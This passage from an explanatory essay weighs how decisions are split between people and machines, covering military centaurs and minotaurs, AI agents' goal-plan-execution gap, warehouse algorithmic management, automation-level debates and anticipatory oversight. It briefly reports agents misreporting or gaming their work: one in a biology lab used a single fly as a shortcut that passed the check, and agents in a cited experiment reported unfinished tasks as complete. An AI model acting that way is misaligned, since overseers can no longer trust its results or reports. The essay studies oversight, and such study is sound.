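Scharre would leave the choice to people because they are better at it and because some choices are theirs to make. The first reason can stop being true. He noted in the CNAS report that human players added nothing to a chess program when they had only 30 to 60 seconds to move. In the U.S. Army War College's podcast episode *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (2023), he went further, saying that people no longer add any value in chess and just get in the way.

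War is much less orderly than chess, but human judgment can fail there too, and Scharre accepts that human errors contributed to the Patriot shootings. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, criticises the widespread belief that human control over the trigger eliminates the risks of autonomous weapons. The second reason still holds despite such failures, because a person can have the right to make a decision without being the best at making it, but it is harder to defend when the worse decisions kill people.

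Speed is another difficulty. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries have defensive weapons with a mode in which the machine fires unless a person stops it, because an attack with many missiles could overwhelm anyone who had to approve each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that autonomy is most valuable when decisions must be fast or communications have failed, but that these are also the conditions in which operators are most prone to automation bias and no person can act as a fail-safe. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), Sparrow and Henschke reject this division of labour because they think machines are better suited to giving orders than to doing much of the physical work.

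### Choices inside the execution

The main objection, which applies even when nobody is in a hurry, is that carrying out a decision involves making more decisions, and whoever carries it out makes them.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American share prices lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. According to the CNAS report, officials first blamed a program that was carrying out one large sale. The sale would normally have taken several hours, but the program finished it within 20 minutes because nobody had programmed it to take price and time into account. High-speed trading programs then reacted to the sale. Later researchers disputed this account, and American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. But if the sale did contribute to the crash, the speed of selling, which looked like a detail of execution, did more harm than the decision to sell.

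*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, finds the same problem in AI agents, systems that take a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. It uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks an agent to do and what the agent does. A language model interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan, which other software carries out using websites, files and programs. The model may misread the goal, the plan may rest on a wrong assumption, and a tool may fail or return something the agent misinterprets. The agent may also revise its plan midway after an error. The user therefore delegates discretion over how to do the task, along with the action itself.

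Engineers built the same chain into much older designs. In *Study and Development of Techniques for Automatic Control of Remote Manipulators* (1976), an operator gives a robot arm a command that describes the task, and the system turns it into a sequence of detailed movements. Because that system was for simple handling tasks, its plans could surprise people in far fewer ways than those of an agent with a web browser.

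Passi and Singh observed the gap in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory normally averages each fly's speeds and then averages across the flies. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

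This weakens the third step of the argument. A nurse can check a pump against the order because the order contains almost everything that matters about the infusion. The scientists wanted more than the flies' average speed, but that was the only part they could check by looking at the answer.

### Booking a trip

Most everyday instructions are more like the fly task than the pump order. Suppose someone tells an agent: "Book me a trip to Edinburgh for the conference on 12 and 13 May, for under £500." The traveller has chosen the place, the dates and the limit, and may feel that the decision is made. The agent finds two return flights and two hotels, each for two nights, which make four possible trips:

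| | Hotel near the conference (£300) | Hotel across the city (£190) |
|---|---|---|
| Early flight, no refund (£140) | £440 | £330 |
| Later flight, refundable (£210) | £510 | £400 |

The instruction excludes one trip of the four. If the £500 also has to cover £80 of meals and local transport, it excludes both trips that use the nearer hotel. To get from the instruction to a booking, the agent has to settle at least the following:

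- what the £500 covers, and whether the traveller wants the cheapest trip or the best one below the limit
- whether going £10 over the limit would matter
- whether to fly at all, or take the train
- how much money an extra hour's sleep, a short walk to the conference or the right to cancel is worth
- which websites to search, and when to stop searching
- whether to pay for the flight or the hotel first, since the other may sell out in the meantime
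- which personal details to hand over, and which terms to accept
- whether to try again when the payment page freezes, at the risk of paying twice

The first two items concern the goal, the next four the plan and the last two the execution. All eight arise even if the agent works perfectly. If the traveller checks the receipt, the total will be below £500 for any of three quite different trips.

People have long left such choices to secretaries and travel agents, who know that few travellers would land at three in the morning to save £5. Language models have also learned many of these conventions, and most of their guesses may be good. But the traveller then decides less than they are supposed to under this allocation, and may not know which choices the model made.

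### What the replies cost

One reply is to give the machine narrow permissions. Users can limit the files and services an agent may reach, or cap its computing time. The traveller could give it access to two booking sites and a payment card with a £500 limit. The agent can't overspend, but it also can't book the £510 trip that the traveller might have preferred, or find a cheaper fare on a third site. The limit also doesn't help it choose among the three trips that fit.

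Armies face the same trade-off when an enemy jams the link to an uncrewed vehicle. Under the rule that Scharre calls "fail-safe", the vehicle may attack only targets that people have already approved, and it can't use lethal force to defend itself, so the army may lose it. The "fail-dangerous" rule also allows limited self-defence. "Fail-deadly" lets the vehicle attack new targets, which makes it more useful but hands it the choice of targets that people were supposed to keep.

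Reversible steps are a second safeguard. The agent can hold a seat without paying for it, though the traveller has to look at the booking before the hold expires. It can also book a fare that the traveller can cancel, but in the Edinburgh example the refundable flight costs £70 more and puts the nearer hotel over budget. Some steps can't be undone, such as sending a passport number to a fraudulent website or putting a drug into a vein. The crew over Serbia could divert their weapon because one of them steered it until the last seconds. That took a trained officer's attention for a single weapon, which is very different from one person commanding many.

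The agent can also ask the administrator what she prefers. AI researchers have shown, in a game-theoretic model called the off-switch game, that a machine unsure of what a person wants can have an incentive to let the person overrule it. But if the agent asks six questions about each trip and she needs two minutes to answer each one, the questions add 12 minutes per trip. Each trip then takes 22 minutes of her day, and she arranges about 22 trips instead of 48. Fares may also rise while the agent waits for her answers. The agent still has to select which questions to ask, and she won't hear about the choices it treats as minor.

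She could avoid the questions by answering them all in advance. The biology laboratory debated how much detail to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but with the maximal one it used more tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, and so cost more. Passi and Singh add that spelling out every important detail places an unreasonable burden on the user and defeats the purpose of delegating. Someone who has specified the flight, the hotel, the order of booking and what to do if the payment page freezes has done most of the work of arranging the trip.

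Writing careful instructions takes less time per task when the instructions can be reused. A company can write its travel rules once and apply them to a thousand trips, and a hospital can do the same with its standard infusions. For a single unusual task, writing careful instructions may take longer than doing the task.

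## The case for machines that direct while people carry out

A machine can also instruct a person, as when the ward's software orders a treatment and a nurse gives the drug. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect armies to work this way in many roles. They replace Scharre's centaur with the minotaur, a monster from Greek myth with a bull's head and a man's body, because they expect AI to do the thinking in these teams and people to do the physical work.

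They make two claims that don't depend on each other. The first is a forecast that machines will take over command roles before they take over most of a soldier's physical work. The second is that an army may have a moral duty to accept direction from machines if doing so saves soldiers' lives.

### Heads before bodies

Early AI researchers expected abstract work that people find difficult, such as mathematics and chess, to be the hardest to automate. Machines became good at both, but things that small children do without thinking, such as climbing stairs or picking up a cup, proved much harder. In a 2023 interview, Sparrow and Henschke used office cleaning as an example. Software can schedule the cleaning, but a person still has to empty the bins.

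Military planners may underrate this difference because their best-known robots fly. A drone meets few obstacles in the air and seldom has to handle anything. On land, robots struggle with mud, snow and forest, and armies need people to move guns into position, build defences and clear buildings. Ships need people to load weapons and service engines. To find targets, however, software can combine information from drones, satellites and helmet cameras faster than a person can.

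Scharre doubts that machines understand context well enough to choose targets. Sparrow and Henschke answer that the context sometimes makes the choice easy. In a given battle, every enemy submarine or tank may be a legitimate target, and software can already tell a tank from civilian objects.

Sparrow and Henschke expect competition to push armies towards letting machines direct soldiers. An army that picks targets faster can strike first, so an army that waits for people to decide may lose. This shift can happen without any general formally putting a machine in command. In 2022 the US Army asked companies about AI that could detect targets and make tactical predictions for soldiers wearing a mixed-reality headset. Such software would formally only advise, but a soldier who can see one street has little reason to overrule software that draws on many sensors, and a mistake could kill the rest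 of the squad. Sparrow and Henschke think the advice will eventually acquire the "force of orders". They suspect this has already happened with C-RAM, since its operators are unlikely to overrule it, although Scharre treats the system as a centaur.

The forecast is weaker at higher levels of command. AI learns games by playing them many times, so it would be well suited to a war that consisted only of moving units on a screen. But a general also has to know how units will perform on real ground, among real civilians. Sparrow and Henschke accept that military simulations are not yet accurate enough about this to produce an AI general.

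### What better robots would change

Robots that caught up with planning software would undermine the forecast. Amazon says it has more than 750,000 mobile robots, but they work in buildings designed for them. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes the resulting division of labour, in which machines do the heavy lifting and the long walks while the people beside them work faster and repeat the same movements more. This fits the forecast, but the paper doesn't test robots on stairs, mud or rubble, so it can't show whether the robots of 2025 and 2026 have narrowed the gap with planning software in the places where soldiers fight. Planning software has also improved since 2023, and the forecast depends on how far robots lag behind it.

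Even if robots caught up, people would not necessarily return to command. Sparrow and Henschke list better robots among the ways to avoid minotaurs, but they warn that software able to cope with the disorder of a battlefield may also make AI better at strategy. An army that had both could do without people at either stage instead of adopting Scharre's centaur model.

### Warehouses and trucks

Amazon's fulfilment centres, where workers collect and pack orders, are the main civilian example of a minotaur. Software assigns each item to wherever it will be quickest to collect, not to a fixed place, so workers couldn't find the goods without the handheld devices that direct them.

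For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied these workers for two years and interviewed 16 of them. Scanners record the time between each worker's scans. One worker said putting a box together should take no more than five seconds. Another said reaching 99.6 per cent of the target rate counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse, and a third said more than two hours of recorded inactivity meant instant dismissal.

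Workers found ways around the system. Some who got a slow route logged out for five minutes so that the software would give it to somebody else. One printed the barcodes of items and shelves and scanned them all in one spot, which raised her rate and saved her repeated trips. These tricks gave workers some say over how they did the job, but little over what they collected. Managers also matter more than the image of a minotaur suggests, because they decide whether to believe a worker's explanation for a gap and can edit the records. The workers felt subordinate to both the software and the managers. This evidence comes from sixteen interviews, which show how the control works but not how common any of this is.

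Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that warehouses with robots had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones, such as strains. They attribute the increase at least partly to a faster pace of work. Because the study compares warehouses with and without robots, it can't isolate the effect of taking direction from software.

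According to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, an internal Amazon study in 2021 estimated that a worker collecting items could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury rose. That is about one every 19 seconds. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the committee's majority staff, says that Amazon decided not to impose this limit. Amazon rejects the report and argues that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as its productivity rose. That is a weak test, because safer equipment could have prevented some injuries while the pace caused others, which is roughly what Burtch and colleagues found.

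People at Amazon chose the pace, and software that enforces a minimum rate could just as easily enforce a maximum. The injuries are therefore a poor argument against machine direction as such. But software makes it easy for a company to hold thousands of workers to whatever pace it picks, including a harmful one.

The other civilian example is long-distance trucking. Software assigns drivers their loads and routes, sensors report on their speed and driving, and some drivers receive automatic penalties. Sparrow and Henschke say that such systems have spread partly because they reduce road deaths.

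Research on the monitoring gives some reason for doubt. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied an American rule requiring truckers to record their working hours electronically. EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), their own account of the results, reports that the worst breaches of the hours limits fell by roughly 36 per cent at first, and by more than 50 per cent under strict enforcement. Crashes did not fall to match. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* gives the weekly number as 1,717 before the rule, 1,912 under light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. Light enforcement ran from December to April, so winter weather may explain some of the rise. But the researchers also found more speeding, which the University of Arkansas says was possibly because drivers were trying to cover more miles in the hours they had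 left. Routing software may still save lives, but that would need separate evidence, because the rule concerns only working hours.

### A duty to take orders

Armies already accept that commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary danger, and the moral claim starts from that duty. Suppose a unit would lose ten soldiers in an operation under a human commander and seven under an AI. Keeping the human in command would then mean three more deaths. Sparrow and Henschke expect AI to reduce friendly fire and to give the enemy less time to shoot. They add that a country fighting a just war has strong reasons to field the most powerful force it can. The argument is conditional, because they present the saving of lives as a prospect rather than a result measured in battle.

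An AI general might use people as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful robot. Sparrow and Henschke distinguish two fears about this. One is that the machine will waste lives, which is a doubt about its competence that a record of winning battles with fewer deaths should remove. The other comes from people who think a machine should have no say over human lives at all, and no record would reassure them.

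Two philosophical traditions support this deeper fear. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as tools for our purposes, and it is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier that kind of respect. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that people who live under someone's arbitrary power are not free, even if nobody uses it against them. Having to give reasons makes power less arbitrary. As Sparrow and Henschke said in their interview, software can produce something that looks like a reason, but it has nothing at stake and doesn't take responsibility for what it says.

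Sparrow and Henschke answer that human command has the same faults. Officers also send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes, and soldiers arguably consent to this when they enlist. This is a good reply to the complaint about using people as tools but a weaker one to the complaint about reasons, because an officer who had no time to explain an order in battle can still explain it at an inquiry. The consent is also doubtful, since someone who enlisted to serve under officers hasn't obviously agreed to serve under software. Sparrow and Henschke concede that putting people under a machine's command still seems wrong, because it seems to express the idea that machines are more important than people.

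It is also hard to assign blame fairly when a machine gives the orders. Parents whose child died on a machine's orders may want to know who was responsible, and Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold a person higher up the chain of command responsible. That person may have had no part in the order and no way to predict it. It would be fairer to blame them for putting the machine in command, if that was their choice.

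Sparrow and Henschke leave the moral question open, describing it as a conflict between Kant's ethics and the view that only consequences count. But they argue that anyone who thinks it wrong for a machine to send soldiers into danger will find it hard to defend a machine that chooses which enemies to kill.

### Scharre's reply

Scharre discussed the argument with Sparrow on the U.S. Army War College podcast in June 2023 and accepted much of the forecast. He noted that a chess program has the same pieces as its human opponent, so its advantage lies entirely in processing information and making decisions, which is also what commanders do. But he did not think the better performer should always decide. When only accuracy matters, as it may in driving, he thought the better performer should do the job. Other tasks may belong to people even if machines would do them better, and he described decisions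 about the use of force as the essence of the military profession.

Scharre also stressed that people choose how to use a technology. China and the United States, for example, use facial recognition very differently. Sparrow answered that an enemy can take the choice away. If the other side hands command to AI and starts winning, it will be hard to refuse to do the same on the ground that taking orders from machines is dehumanising. Scharre granted that a country that neglects its defence could cease to exist. Neither welcomes minotaurs, and they disagree mostly about how far competition allows countries to refuse them.

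Some of Sparrow's evidence favours Scharre. When Sparrow asked people who said AI would outperform humans whether they would build their next submarines with no space for a crew, few said yes. Scharre observed that armed forces were adopting AI slowly, and put AI spending at about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. Sparrow also said that no machine should decide to start a war.

Whether people or machines are in charge depends partly on how much of an organisation one looks at. An Uber driver follows an algorithm's directions, but people run the company. In their Modern War Institute article, Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox accept that machine direction may be appropriate in the fighting, but want people to keep control of strategy. In such an army, generals would direct machines (the centaur model) and machines would direct the infantry (the minotaur model).

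### When advice becomes an order

If the cognitive stage includes choosing what to do, it covers both hospital software that reports a probable infection and software that issues a treatment order. But a doctor who receives the report still has to choose the treatment, while a nurse who receives the order does not.

The difference may not be visible on the screen. A shopper's phone and a warehouse scanner could both display "aisle 12, shelf 3". The shopper can look at other shelves, take her time or go home. The warehouse worker has no other way to find the item, and his rate falls if he hesitates. He still has causal influence, because the item stays on the shelf until he picks it up, but he has neither formal nor real authority over what he collects. He may also have to answer for delays he didn't cause. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said she misses more targets when the conveyors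 break down.

Knowing the stage at which a machine works is therefore not enough to tell who is in charge. A hospital could give its nurses time to examine the patient, access to the laboratory results and the right to refuse an order without penalty. The software would do the same work as before, but the nurses would have much more say over the treatment.

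## The case against assigning machines to one stage

Some researchers think designers should stop asking which stage of a decision a machine should take, though they disagree about what to ask instead.

### When one activity covers several stages

If the doctor isn't sure why the patient's blood pressure is falling, she can have the pump give a measured amount of fluid quickly and then watch the monitor. If the pressure rises and stays up, the patient probably lacked fluid. If it rises and then sinks again, bleeding becomes more likely. The infusion is both a treatment and a test, and its result informs her next decision. Even if the hospital assigns diagnosis to the doctor and execution to the machine, she can't diagnose without knowing exactly what the pump delivered and when.

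*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) calls levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for designing complex teams of people and machines, largely because levels leave out how team members depend on each other. Its alternative, coactive design, assumes that people and machines work on an activity side by side and adjust to each other as they go. For each activity, the designer asks what each party can do alone, where it needs the other, and where help would be useful but not necessary.

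A pump and a nurse can each detect problems with a drip that the other may miss. The pump can detect a blocked tube because the pressure in the tube rises, but it may miss fluid leaking into the tissue around the vein, which can leave the pressure almost unchanged. A nurse can see the swelling from a leak, but she spends only a few minutes an hour at the bedside and relies on the pump to detect blockages that start while she is elsewhere.

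In a 2014 article, *Coactive Design*, Johnson and several of the same co-authors turned such dependencies into requirements. Each party must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. The pump might show how much it has delivered and when the bag will run out, and let the nurse pause the infusion without losing the settings. A designer who knew only that the pump was assigned to execution would have no particular reason to include these features.

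### What levels leave out

Levels of automation have also disappointed people who tried to use them at work. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite an American aviation report on airlines that ranked cockpit automation from low to high and wrote the ranks into their policies. After some experience, several concluded that no such ranking existed. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director (a display that guides their steering) on or off separately. Those three features alone allow eight combinations, and it is hard to say whether the autopilot without the automatic throttle ranks above or below the automatic throttle without the autopilot. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots pick the combination that suited the situation. In 2014, a software architect from the oil services company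 Schlumberger asked a workshop on automated drilling whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

Both cases count more against a single scale of automation levels than against stages. Parasuraman and colleagues had already replaced the single scale with a separate level for each stage, and they presented the result as an objective basis for deciding what to automate. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that adding more scales, for each stage or each cockpit function, would let researchers describe particular systems but not predict anything about the next one. They suspect that the concepts themselves are faulty. They also list questions from their work on nuclear plants that research on levels had not helped them answer, including whether the crew should deal with many automated systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one operator should handle that exchange or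 the whole crew should follow it.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he plots the two on separate axes. An airbag is highly automated and gives people no control in the moment, a piano is the reverse, and a mousetrap has little of either. Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both when a task is complex and poorly understood. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make more precise cuts than she could by hand.

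The chart corrects a mistake, but it gives designers little help when the person and the machine disagree. If the doctor sets one dose and the software calculates another, the pump can deliver only one, and the chart does not show which it should be. The critics of levels also do not agree on a replacement. Shneiderman rejects the suggestion, which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues, that computers are "co-active partners". He thinks computers should support people's work and leave the responsibility with people.

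### Wickens's defence

Christopher Wickens, one of the three researchers who proposed the four-stage model, defends it as a simplification that designers can adapt. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) argues that making the model simpler in some respects and more elaborate in others would meet some of the complaints about its use in design. The main simplification, the degree of automation, comes with a rule of thumb that automation at later stages and higher levels helps more when it works and causes more trouble when it fails. Slides from NASA reduce the four stages to two, "what's going on" and "what do we do?", with the division before selection.

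A rule of thumb is useful when someone must choose between two designs before either exists. A hospital comparing software that displays a diagnosis with software that also orders the drug can see at once which one needs better preparation for failure, without first working out every dependency between the nurse and the pump. But the rule has to be true, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it holds for skilled operators of complex plants. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment did not test it properly.

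The engineer David Kaber started this exchange with an article on the weaknesses of levels of automation. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the criticisms he noted included that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome or address the right design question. He still wanted to keep them, partly because researchers had nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a theory can be wrong before anyone has a replacement. That is true of theories, but designers working to a deadline still have to use some framework.

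Kaber later suggested using both approaches at different times. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) assigns levels of automation mainly to the concept phase, when designers list the feasible ways to divide the work. Coactive design comes in during detailed design and testing, because it requires data on what each party can do and how the work will flow. This seems the best compromise available, since designers can't say what a nurse needs from a pump without some idea of what kind of pump it will be.

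Coactive design is therefore a good guide to designing displays, alarms and controls, but it is less useful for deciding who has authority. Even if the analysis showed that the doctor and the software can each catch some of the other's wrong diagnoses, the hospital would still have to decide whose diagnosis to follow when they differ.

### Proposing and approving

Companies have long had to settle who may decide what. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen described a common solution, dividing a decision into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. The table applies these steps to a large company and to a ward where software proposes treatments and runs the pump.

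| Step | In a large company | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Managers propose a new factory. | Software diagnoses an infection and proposes antibiotics. |
| Ratification | The board approves or rejects the plan. | A doctor approves or rejects the treatment. |
| Implementation | Managers have the factory built. | The software runs the pump. |
| Monitoring | The board judges the managers' results and rewards them accordingly. | The doctor checks the patient's recovery and the system's performance. |

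Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". The owner of a corner shop can do all four, because she loses her own money when she makes a mistake. The managers of a large company mostly risk other people's money, so Fama and Jensen expect such companies to survive only if someone else approves the managers' plans and judges the results. The managers still propose the plans because they have the detailed knowledge.

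On the ward, this division does not separate thinking from acting, because the machine does most of the cognitive work and all of the physical work. The doctor approves the machine's choice before it acts and judges the result afterward. This resembles level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer carries out its choice if a person approves, but level 5 doesn't cover who judges the result. Under Fama and Jensen's division, the software should not judge its own work, so the hospital would need evidence of the patient's recovery that doesn't come from the software, such as a doctor's own examination.

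The economists' reason for separating the jobs carries over, since software loses nothing when a patient gets the wrong drug, but their remedies carry over less well. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that economic theories of delegation assume an agent with its own interests, which a contract can align through incentives. With an AI agent, they think the problem is instead that its tendencies may diverge from its instructions. A hospital can't influence a pump through pay, as a board can with a manager, but it can restrict the pump's software, withdraw it or put penalties in the developer's contract.

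Approval is also only as good as the information behind it. A board can get outside information from auditors, while a doctor who sees only the software's summary has less to check it against. There is also no obvious way to divide an AI agent's work into single decisions for a person to approve, whereas a board can approve a factory without approving every door in it.

Suppose an agent handles 40 emails an hour for the head of a research group, and she needs a minute to approve each reply. Approving them all would take 40 minutes of every hour. If only five of the emails matter, approving those would take five minutes, but someone has to pick them out. If the agent picks them, it determines how much she controls. A designer can use Fama and Jensen's division to decide who should approve the machine's proposals, but not to decide which of its thousands of small choices should count as proposals.

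### Before and after the run

Baum and colleagues use an email agent of this kind as their main example. They argue that checking every action as it happens would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent, while occasional reviews of its overall record come too late to prevent harm that builds up gradually. They therefore want people to do more of their oversight before the agent starts and after it finishes, which they call anticipatory oversight. This approach builds on Sheridan's five roles for the human supervisor, moving effort from monitoring to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

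Before the run, the person writes a "normative agenda", a document that sets the terms on which the agent may act. It has four kinds of content. For the research head's agent, they might be:

- **Purposes:** answer routine mail promptly and keep her calendar free for important meetings.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** the agent may decline meetings but may not send anyone an unpublished manuscript.
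- **Considerations:** supervising students and protecting colleagues' confidential work matter when no rule settles a case.
- **Escalation triggers:** the agent must stop and ask her if a journalist mentions a legal complaint.

The agent then works without asking about each step. Afterwards she reads its records, compares them with the agenda and revises the agenda for the next round. Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to list every relevant value in advance. People often discover what they care about by seeing an agent neglect it.

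In their example, the agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. Suppose 100 people ask for meetings in a month, 30 of them students, and the agent turns down 12 students and 8 others. That is 40 per cent of the students and about 11 per cent of everyone else, a pattern nobody could see by checking one refusal. The research head notices it at the end of the month and adds a trigger that makes the agent ask her once it has declined three students. If the next month brought the same requests, she would decide the last nine of the 12 student requests that the agent would otherwise have declined.

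The trigger also shows why Baum and colleagues regard anticipatory oversight as adding to live oversight rather than replacing it. The agenda specifies in advance when the agent must hand a decision back, but some part of the system still has to recognise that the moment has come. Counting refusals to students is easy, but recognising that an attachment is confidential may take the same judgment she hoped to delegate.

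Their account also resolves the complaint that levels don't identify who is responsible. The research head must answer for any harm her role requires her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. Answering means giving reasons, and she deserves blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. The failure is hers if she leaves something important out of the agenda or never reads the records, while the provider must answer if the system can't represent the agenda properly or the agent doesn't follow it. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm.

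This guidance is more practical than a stage or a level because it tells people what to write down and what to look for. It suits repeated work, where each round can correct the last. It helps much less with a single decision that nobody can undo, such as an agent sending out a colleague's manuscript, which inspection can detect but not reverse.

Inspection also depends on accurate records. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers attacked working AI agents and found, among other failures, that agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. The research head would therefore have to check the sent mail and the calendar as well as the agent's account. Baum and colleagues admit that the method takes regular time and attention, and that agendas and inspections could become a ritual that only looks like control.

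They conclude that people must be able to express the agenda as reasons, check the agent's conduct against it and revise it reliably. They think current agents probably don't allow this in any demanding sense. If a high-risk use requires anticipatory oversight, they say organisations should put it off until the systems improve.

For lower-risk uses, the research head still has to decide which stages to assign to a person and which to the agent, but the agenda lets her decide separately for each kind of email and change the assignment later. She might let the agent draft replies to journalists but send them herself, and let it both write and send replies about room bookings.

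### A loop for companies

Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, offer companies a way to make such assignments. They describe an action as a loop in which a trigger leads to a decision, which is then executed, with an optional control after either step. Selecting an option is part of the decision. Including the trigger is useful because a machine that determines when a decision arises has influence before anyone compares options. The controls come during or after the action, while the agenda of Baum and colleagues is in place before it starts.

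The person, the machine or both can have agency over the loop. Marx and colleagues would base the choice on what the company knows and on four features of the problem: whether it is routine, how serious the consequences are, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. This knowledge includes the company's rules and procedures and facts about its world, in a form the machine can use.

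In the first of two manufacturing cases, a machine checks the paint on each car part for defects, and the part then stays on the line or is removed. The company has thousands of past examples, the goal is clear, the only options are to accept or reject, and mistakes are tolerable, so the machine can judge and sort the parts on its own. If a new kind of part appears, the machine still does both, but a person checks its work.

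The second case is choosing a site for a new factory. The goal may be clear, but the situation is new, there are many possible sites, and a mistake would be very costly. Marx and colleagues would let the machine screen locations and challenge the managers' reasoning if the company has written down its criteria. They think the machine is unlikely to be given full control, partly because dealing with the people affected requires a feel for social norms.

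The two cases are easy because nearly all the features point the same way. A chemical plant is a harder case. Much of its work is routine and has clear goals, which favours the machine, but one error can spread through the plant and cause a disaster. Marx and colleagues note that such plants rely on standard procedures and extra controls, but give no weights for balancing one feature against another. Their position paper illustrates the proposal with cases, but they have not tested whether companies that follow it make better decisions.

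They leave the allocation to an "orchestrator", which may be a person or an AI. They also suggest that a machine should reduce its own role when it meets a problem its knowledge doesn't cover, as with the unfamiliar car part. That works only if the machine can detect that the part is unfamiliar. If it can't, it will keep sorting parts by itself, and no person will know there was anything to check.

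## When to take advice and when to delegate: results from game theory

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, can supply some of the weights that Marx and colleagues leave out, at least in simple cases. Economists built most of the models with companies in mind. A "principal", such as a director, needs a decision, and an "agent", such as a manager, knows more about it but wants something slightly different. The agent may be a person or a machine. The principal can ask for advice and then choose, or she can delegate the choice, so the line between advice and delegation falls before selection.

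### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how one party can have the right to make a decision while another effectively makes it. In the model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. Some would be disastrous, so neither party will pick one blindly. When the principal has the right to decide, she picks her own favourite if she has found out what the projects are worth. If only the agent has found out, she approves his favourite because it is good for her on average. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and it gives the agent real authority without formal authority.

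Let B be the value to the principal of her best project, and α the fraction of B that she gets on average from the agent's favourite. E is the chance that she learns the facts, and e the chance that he does. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect:

- E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B if she keeps the right to decide
- e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B if she delegates it

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.8, E is 0.3 and e is 0.6. She can expect 63.6 if she keeps the right to decide and 60 if she gives it up. The difference comes entirely from cases where both know the facts and she would have overruled him. With E and e fixed, keeping the right is never worse for her.

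Aghion and Tirole's main argument for delegation is that it changes E and e. An agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate, and the principal has less. If delegation raised the agent's chance of learning the facts to 0.8 and lowered the principal's to 0.2, her expected payoff would be 68, and she would also do less work.

This argument is weak for most software. A diagnostic program searches just as thoroughly even if doctors ignored its last ten suggestions. The hospital would mainly save the doctors' time by delegating to it.

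The model's account of rubber-stamping applies better to machines. Aghion and Tirole find that a principal with too many decisions to make, or too little time for each, investigates less and approves more. In the example, the agent has real authority in the 42 per cent of cases where he knows the facts and the principal doesn't. If overwork cut her chance of learning them from 0.3 to 0.05, that share would rise to 57 per cent without any change in the rules. Aghion and Tirole think some overload is good for a company because it encourages subordinates to show initiative, but a hospital ward gets no such benefit when doctors are too busy to check its software.

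### Advice from an interested party

A principal who receives a proposal could also learn something from it and then choose a different action. How much she can learn depends on what the adviser wants. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), using a model of "cheap talk", messages that don't directly affect payoffs and that nobody can verify.

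Suppose a patient needs a dose between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The doctor wants to give exactly the dose needed but doesn't know what it is. The software has the exact figure, but its target is higher by a fixed amount b, its bias, perhaps because a drug company designed it. The doctor knows about the bias. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the dose given and that party's target, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

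If the doctor delegates, every dose is too high by b, and she loses b². If she gets no advice, she gives everyone a dose of 0.5 and loses 1/12 (about 0.083) on average.

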